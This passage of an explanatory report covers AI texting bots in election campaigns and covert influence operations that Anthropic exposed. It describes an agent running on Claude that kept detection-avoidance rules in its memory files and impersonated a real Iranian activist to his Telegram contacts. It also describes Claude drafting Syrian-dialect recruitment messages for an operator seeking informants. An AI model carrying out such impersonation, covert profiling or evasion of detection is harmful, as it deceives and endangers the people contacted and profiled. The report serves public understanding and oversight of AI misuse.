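Javaid reports that campaigns in California and North Dakota must tell people in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant. That is stricter than the wording of California's 2019 law, and it is unclear whether North Dakota's law requires disclosure in text messages. North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1167* includes text among the kinds of political content it covers. But according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill mandating disclosure of use of artificial intelligence in political communications*, the law, in force since August 2025, requires a disclaimer only when AI impersonates a human "visually or audibly". A bot that texts in the candidate's voice might be impersonating someone, but the requirement may not apply because the impersonation is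 in writing.

North Dakota also extended its ban on false political advertising to text messages. According to KVRR's *Gov. Armstrong signs 2 bills affecting North Dakota political communications, advertising*, anyone who publishes an untrue advert knowingly, or with reckless disregard for the truth, can be guilty of a misdemeanour. A campaign that kept using a bot after learning that it gave false answers might be committing this offence, if a court counted the bot's replies as adverts.

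Most other state laws on AI in politics deal with deepfakes. Deseret News counts 29 states that ban political deepfakes or require a label on them, and those laws cover images, video and voices rather than text messages. In July 2026 New Jersey was considering a rule that would make campaigns disclose when they use generative AI to provide election information.

### Answers for voters, data for campaigns

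Supporters of these tools argue that voters get quick answers to their own questions. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for the House in West Virginia, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" but used a texting bot to help people feel listened to. In three experiments reported in Macdonald (2026), nearly 2,900 young voters with no party affiliation used a chatbot that gave voting advice based on their priorities. They learned a lot, but the experiments found no effect on whether they adopted a party affiliation. However, that chatbot was not run on behalf of a candidate, and a campaign has little reason to have its bot explain an opponent's best argument.

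Accuracy matters most when people ask how to vote. Bode and Groome describe an audit in which general-purpose chatbots correctly answered about 92 to 95% of questions on voting procedures and eligibility, and did worse in Spanish than in English. At that rate, 500 to 800 of every 10,000 answers would be wrong. A campaign bot given the correct dates and rules should do better, but the lower accuracy in Spanish is a reason to test Carroll's promise of service in any language.

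Some of the strongest criticism comes from competitors. Josh Justice, who runs Peerly, a seller of conventional texting software, told Javaid that using generative AI to communicate with voters is unethical, though a disclaimer makes it "a lot better". Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which works for progressive campaigns, warned that people can get a chatbot to make horrific statements in the candidate's voice. Both companies would lose business if campaigns switched to AI, but the risk of errors is real, as Ashley's false answers show.

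Disclosure may do campaigns little harm, since chatbots that people knew were AI still persuaded them in the experiments. Andrew Missey, Convos's other co-founder, told *Campaigns & Elections* that some people have longer conversations when they know they are texting with a bot, though he called this evidence anecdotal. Convos encourages clients to disclose the bot in the opening text but, according to that article, does not require it. Santalucia said clients are reluctant to discuss the tools publicly, partly because they don't know how voters will react.

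Voters also don't learn from a disclaimer what happens to their answers. Someone who asks a bot about abortion or medical debt may not expect a campaign to add the exchange to a file under their name. The petition experiments suggested that such data may help a campaign more in choosing whom to contact than in choosing what to say. Privacy law offers limited protection. California's Consumer Privacy Act, for example, applies to for-profit businesses, so it generally doesn't cover the campaigns themselves.

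## AI conversations under a false identity: an Iranian exile campaign

When a texting bot wrote to Wisconsin voters for a political group, about one person in a hundred replied. The operators of an Iranian campaign instead started conversations by having Claude pose as a real activist on the messaging app Telegram and talk politics with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise an AI was involved.

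Anthropic labelled the operation GTG-84006 and linked it to an exile group, the People's Mojahedin Organisation of Iran (MEK), and its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI). The MEK took part in the 1979 revolution against the Shah, soon turned against the new Islamic Republic, and now has its main camp in Albania. Its rivals in the opposition include monarchists who support the Shah's family, the Pahlavis. The campaign attacked the Iranian government and the monarchists and promoted a ten-point plan by the NCRI's president, Maryam Rajavi.

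### How the parts fitted together

The operators shared an AI agent named Viktor, which ran on Claude. A model does not remember earlier sessions by itself, so an agent's software saves notes in memory files and gives them to the model in each new session. Viktor's files listed banned words, approved sources, rules for managing accounts and ways to avoid detection. One operator added the MEK's founding doctrine as "strategic base data" for the others to reuse.

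These files let the agent keep producing content without a person directing each session. People still decided what the campaign should say. A committee approved content, and correctors passed drafts up to managers.

The network scraped more than 500 social media channels and grouped people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. Anthropic thinks the groups were probably for tailoring messages to each audience. The network also analysed 51,944 archived messages to write psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. Reading them once, at ten seconds each, would take a person 144 hours, or more than three working weeks.

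For the impersonation, the agent read about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts to learn his style, and an operator told it in Persian that it was now that person. Even at 100 tokens a post, reading them all once would cost about $8 at $10 per million tokens. The posts would also have helped the agent avoid contradicting what he had written about past events, but not what he had told a friend in person.

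Other parts of the campaign worked more like the persona networks in Malaysia and Kenya. Software coordinated when groups of Instagram accounts posted. The accounts' first posts avoided naming the MEK so that they would look like neutral news. AI-generated presenters, made to look like ordinary Iranians, promoted Rajavi's plan in Persian. The operators also spread a fabricated video about a member of the Pahlavi family.

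### Who controlled the activist's account?

Anthropic writes that an operator had the agent "clone" the activist's personal account, but does not explain how. The operators may have broken into the real account or set up a lookalike. The activist may also have given them access, though that is less likely because Anthropic describes the case as impersonation. Heidarnejad (2026) says in *گزارش آنتروپیک درباره عملیات نفوذ آنلاین منتسب به مجاهدین خلق*, an article for the Persian-language news site Gooya, that the activist did not know about the impersonation, but Anthropic's findings do not establish that.

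Whether the activist had agreed affects who was deceived. If he had, his contacts would have been wrong only about who was typing, because the views would still have been his. If he had not, the operators could have attributed any opinion to him.

### Why borrowed trust is different

A chatbot that texts strangers needs to message about 2,200 people to start 20 conversations at the Wisconsin response rate of 0.9%. If two-thirds of an activist's contacts answer him, 30 messages are enough. The two-thirds figure is only an assumption, but people are surely more likely to answer someone they know.

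Trust also affects what someone believes once a conversation has started. People can judge a stranger's argument on its merits, but they usually have to take a friend's word for an event the friend claims to know about. The impersonation accounts sent a fabricated breaking-news headline to more than 30 contacts at once, and a contact could believe it just because they trusted the apparent sender. If a contact forwards the headline, the next reader gets it from a real person who believes it. This hides the claim's origin without a fake newspaper or a paid influencer. Nobody has reported how many contacts believed the headline or passed it on.

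The MEK has a particular reason to speak through somebody else, since its own claims may not be believed. In February 2026 it announced that 250 of its members had attacked a site near the supreme leader's residence in Tehran and that 100 had died. Middle East Forum's *Mojahedin-e Khalq Lies About Attacking Khamenei’s Compound Erode Its Credibility* points out that there was no footage, photograph or verified eyewitness account. The think tank is strongly critical of the MEK. But readers who share its doubts would probably trust a headline from an activist they knew more than one from the group.

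Impersonating a trusted activist has limits as a means of persuasion. His contacts probably agree with him about the government already, so there may be few minds to change. They may be more open to persuasion about which part of the opposition to support. But if he had never shown any sympathy for the MEK, sudden praise for Rajavi would make them suspicious. The operators would have been safer using his identity to criticise the monarchists than to recommend their own side.

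Neither covert field experiment involved a relationship, so it is unclear how much a relationship adds to the effect of a conversation. Researchers could hardly test this directly, because they would have to impersonate people to their friends.

Operators can also impersonate organisations. Another operation in the same report, which Anthropic linked with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, used a front group that copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation. Its operator also used the name of a Sudanese human rights organisation and wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, deliberately keeping any mention of the UAE out of both speeches. Anthropic could not confirm that the testimony reached the council. An impersonated activist's friends might notice something wrong because they know his habits, but an organisation's name can impress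 diplomats who have never met its staff.

### Dangers for people inside Iran

People who thought they were talking to an activist they knew were talking to a network tied to the MEK. Such contact is dangerous in Iran, which treats the group as a terrorist organisation and has executed people for belonging to it. The Middle East Forum article argues that the government has used the MEK for decades as a "convenient bogeyman" to justify repression. Someone who wanted nothing to do with the group could have incriminating messages on their phone without knowing it, and so had no chance to decide whether to take the risk or what to leave out.

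The profiles are a separate danger because a list of people sorted by city, politics and arrest history would be very useful to the Iranian security services, which keep similar files. Anthropic also banned 16 accounts from two units that it linked to Iran's domestic security agencies. One of the units claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. Each file in the units' shared case system had a tab headed "action", and the system recorded people's beliefs, criminal records and social media accounts.

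There is no evidence that the security services obtained the MEK-linked profiles, but Albanian police have seized some of the group's computers before, when they raided its camp under a court order in June 2023, as Heidarnejad recounts. The people profiled had no say in how the operators stored their data and probably did not know that the profiles existed.

The security services could also adopt the method. Anthropic found that somebody working in the same place as one of the Iranian units had used Claude to imitate three Iranian writers for propaganda. A police officer could use the same kind of imitation to pose as an activist and ask the activist's contacts who was planning to attend a protest. Fear of this might force activists to stop trusting one another's messages, which would make it harder to organise even if nobody impersonated them.

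### What the evidence supports

Anthropic rated the operation Category Two on the Breakout Scale because it used several platforms but distributed its material through the network's own accounts and the NCRI's media. The rating gives little information about the private conversations. Anthropic could not confirm how much genuine engagement the public accounts drew, and it did not publish the number of conversations or measure any change in beliefs.

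The evidence that the operation was connected to the NCRI is stronger than the evidence that the council's leaders ran it. At least four of the people involved worked for the council's official media outlets. They followed the same playbook in every workspace, and their notes referred to the MEK's leadership. Anthropic considers central direction likely but could not verify it. The operators did not share account infrastructure, and they repeatedly used the phrase "per our contract", so some of them may have been contractors. The approval committee could also have belonged to a single media outlet.

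An earlier case makes the link more plausible but doesn't prove it. According to Heidarnejad, Facebook removed a network of 128 accounts, 41 pages and 21 groups in Albania in April 2021 and attributed it to the MEK.

The MEK had not taken a position on Anthropic's findings when Heidarnejad wrote in September, and the NCRI does not seem to have replied directly since. In October the NCRI's website did publicise OpenAI's exposure of the Iranian operation that had placed articles under invented bylines (Kia 2026, *Iran’s Propaganda Machine Has Found a New Tool*).

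The closest thing to a rebuttal came from a website sympathetic to the MEK, after Responsible Statecraft published an article accusing the group of using AI to spread propaganda. Aslani (2026), in *Responsible Statecraft’s selective attack on Iran’s opposition conceals Tehran’s AI operations*, objected that such allegations can overshadow the Iranian government's documented activities. The government's operations are larger and better documented, but that doesn't affect whether the network impersonated an activist.

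Outside reporting has added little independent evidence. Radio Farda's *گزارش آنتروپیک از نقش هوش مصنوعی در عملیات تبلیغاتی و امنیتی*, published by the Persian service of the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, mentions the MEK-linked network alongside operations by the Iranian state. Bezhan's English article for RFE/RL, *Anthropic Disrupts Iran’s Use Of Claude To Spread Propaganda, Spy On Dissidents*, leads with the state's operations. The activist's contacts could say much more about what happened, but those in Iran would take a serious risk by speaking publicly.

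### Recruiting informants in Syrian Arabic

A China-aligned operator used similar methods to recruit informants in Syria, targeting people who might have access to Uyghur units in the country's new army. The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in western China. The operator offered to pay for reports on these units, which the Chinese government calls terrorist groups. Anthropic labelled the case GTG-14010 and concluded, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

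The operator worked in Chinese and did not know Arabic. Software separate from Claude collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned the messages into Chinese-language records and helped pick out people who might be vulnerable because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. The operator especially looked for people with relatives still in Xinjiang, whom the Chinese authorities could threaten.

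Claude then drafted messages in Syrian dialect over several days, translated the replies as they came in and advised the operator on what to write next. Arabic speakers rarely chat in the formal language of newspapers, so textbook Arabic would sound wrong in a private message. An intelligence service would once have needed a trusted Arabic speaker for this work, preferably one who knew Syrian military vocabulary.

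The operator could not tell whether the messages sounded natural, so Claude also played an Arabic-speaking expert and checked them. This is less reliable than a check by a Syrian, because a model that makes a mistake in dialect may miss the same mistake when it reviews the text. Claude declined several requests, including ones for covert interrogation and for creating large numbers of fake personas.

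| | MEK-linked operation | China-aligned operation |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Shape opinion about Iran's government and opposition | Recruit informants on Uyghur units |
| Why people might reply | They knew the activist | They needed money or had other vulnerabilities |
| What the AI did in conversations | Wrote as the activist | Drafted, translated and advised the operator |
| Published result | Fabricated headline sent to more than 30 contacts | No recruits reported |

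Slow one-to-one conversations are better suited to recruitment than to shifting public opinion, because recruitment can succeed with far fewer people. Changing 20 minds in a country of about 90 million achieves almost nothing unless those people are unusually influential, while an intelligence service that recruits one soldier in the right unit may have achieved all it wanted. Anthropic's title for the MEK-linked case also mentions recruiting inside Iran, but its findings do not describe anyone joining. If recruitment was an aim, a few dozen conversations could have been worth the effort even if public opinion did not change.

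### What still limits one-to-one deception

A model can write the messages and sustain long conversations, but an operator still has to find the right people. Profiles built from social media may be unreliable because Iranians who fear arrest have good reason to post little or mislead. A mistaken profile does limited harm to an advertising campaign, but in Syria it could lead the operator to offer money to a loyal soldier who reports the approach.

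Trusted accounts are scarcer than fake ones. An operator who loses a fake account on X can open another, but an activist has only one account that friends have known for years. The operator would have to steal it, and the owner may notice. An operator who instead imitates the activist from a new account has to explain the change of number. Each impersonated person also has a limited number of contacts, so the operator can't scale up simply by running more copies of the model.

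Anthropic banned an account that it linked to the surveillance vendor S2T. The account had used Claude to write posts for fake supporters and opponents of the Iranian government. The posts may have been meant to make fake accounts credible enough to enter private groups. Anthropic found no evidence that the project had gone beyond a pilot.

Every conversation also gives somebody a chance to discover the deception. If each one carries the same independent risk *d* of exposing the operation, then after *n* conversations:

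chance of staying hidden = (1 − *d*)ⁿ

If each conversation carries a 1% risk of discovery, the chance of staying hidden is 74% after 30 conversations, 37% after 100 and 5% after 300. The real risk is unknown and would vary from one contact to another. Discovery also does more damage to this kind of campaign than to one aimed at strangers, because an activist's friends often know one another. A friend who gets an odd answer can phone the activist, who can warn the others the same day.

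The instructions in Viktor's memory files, including those on avoiding detection, also passed through Anthropic's systems. An open-weight model would remove that risk, but the activist's friends could still ask about something he had never written down.
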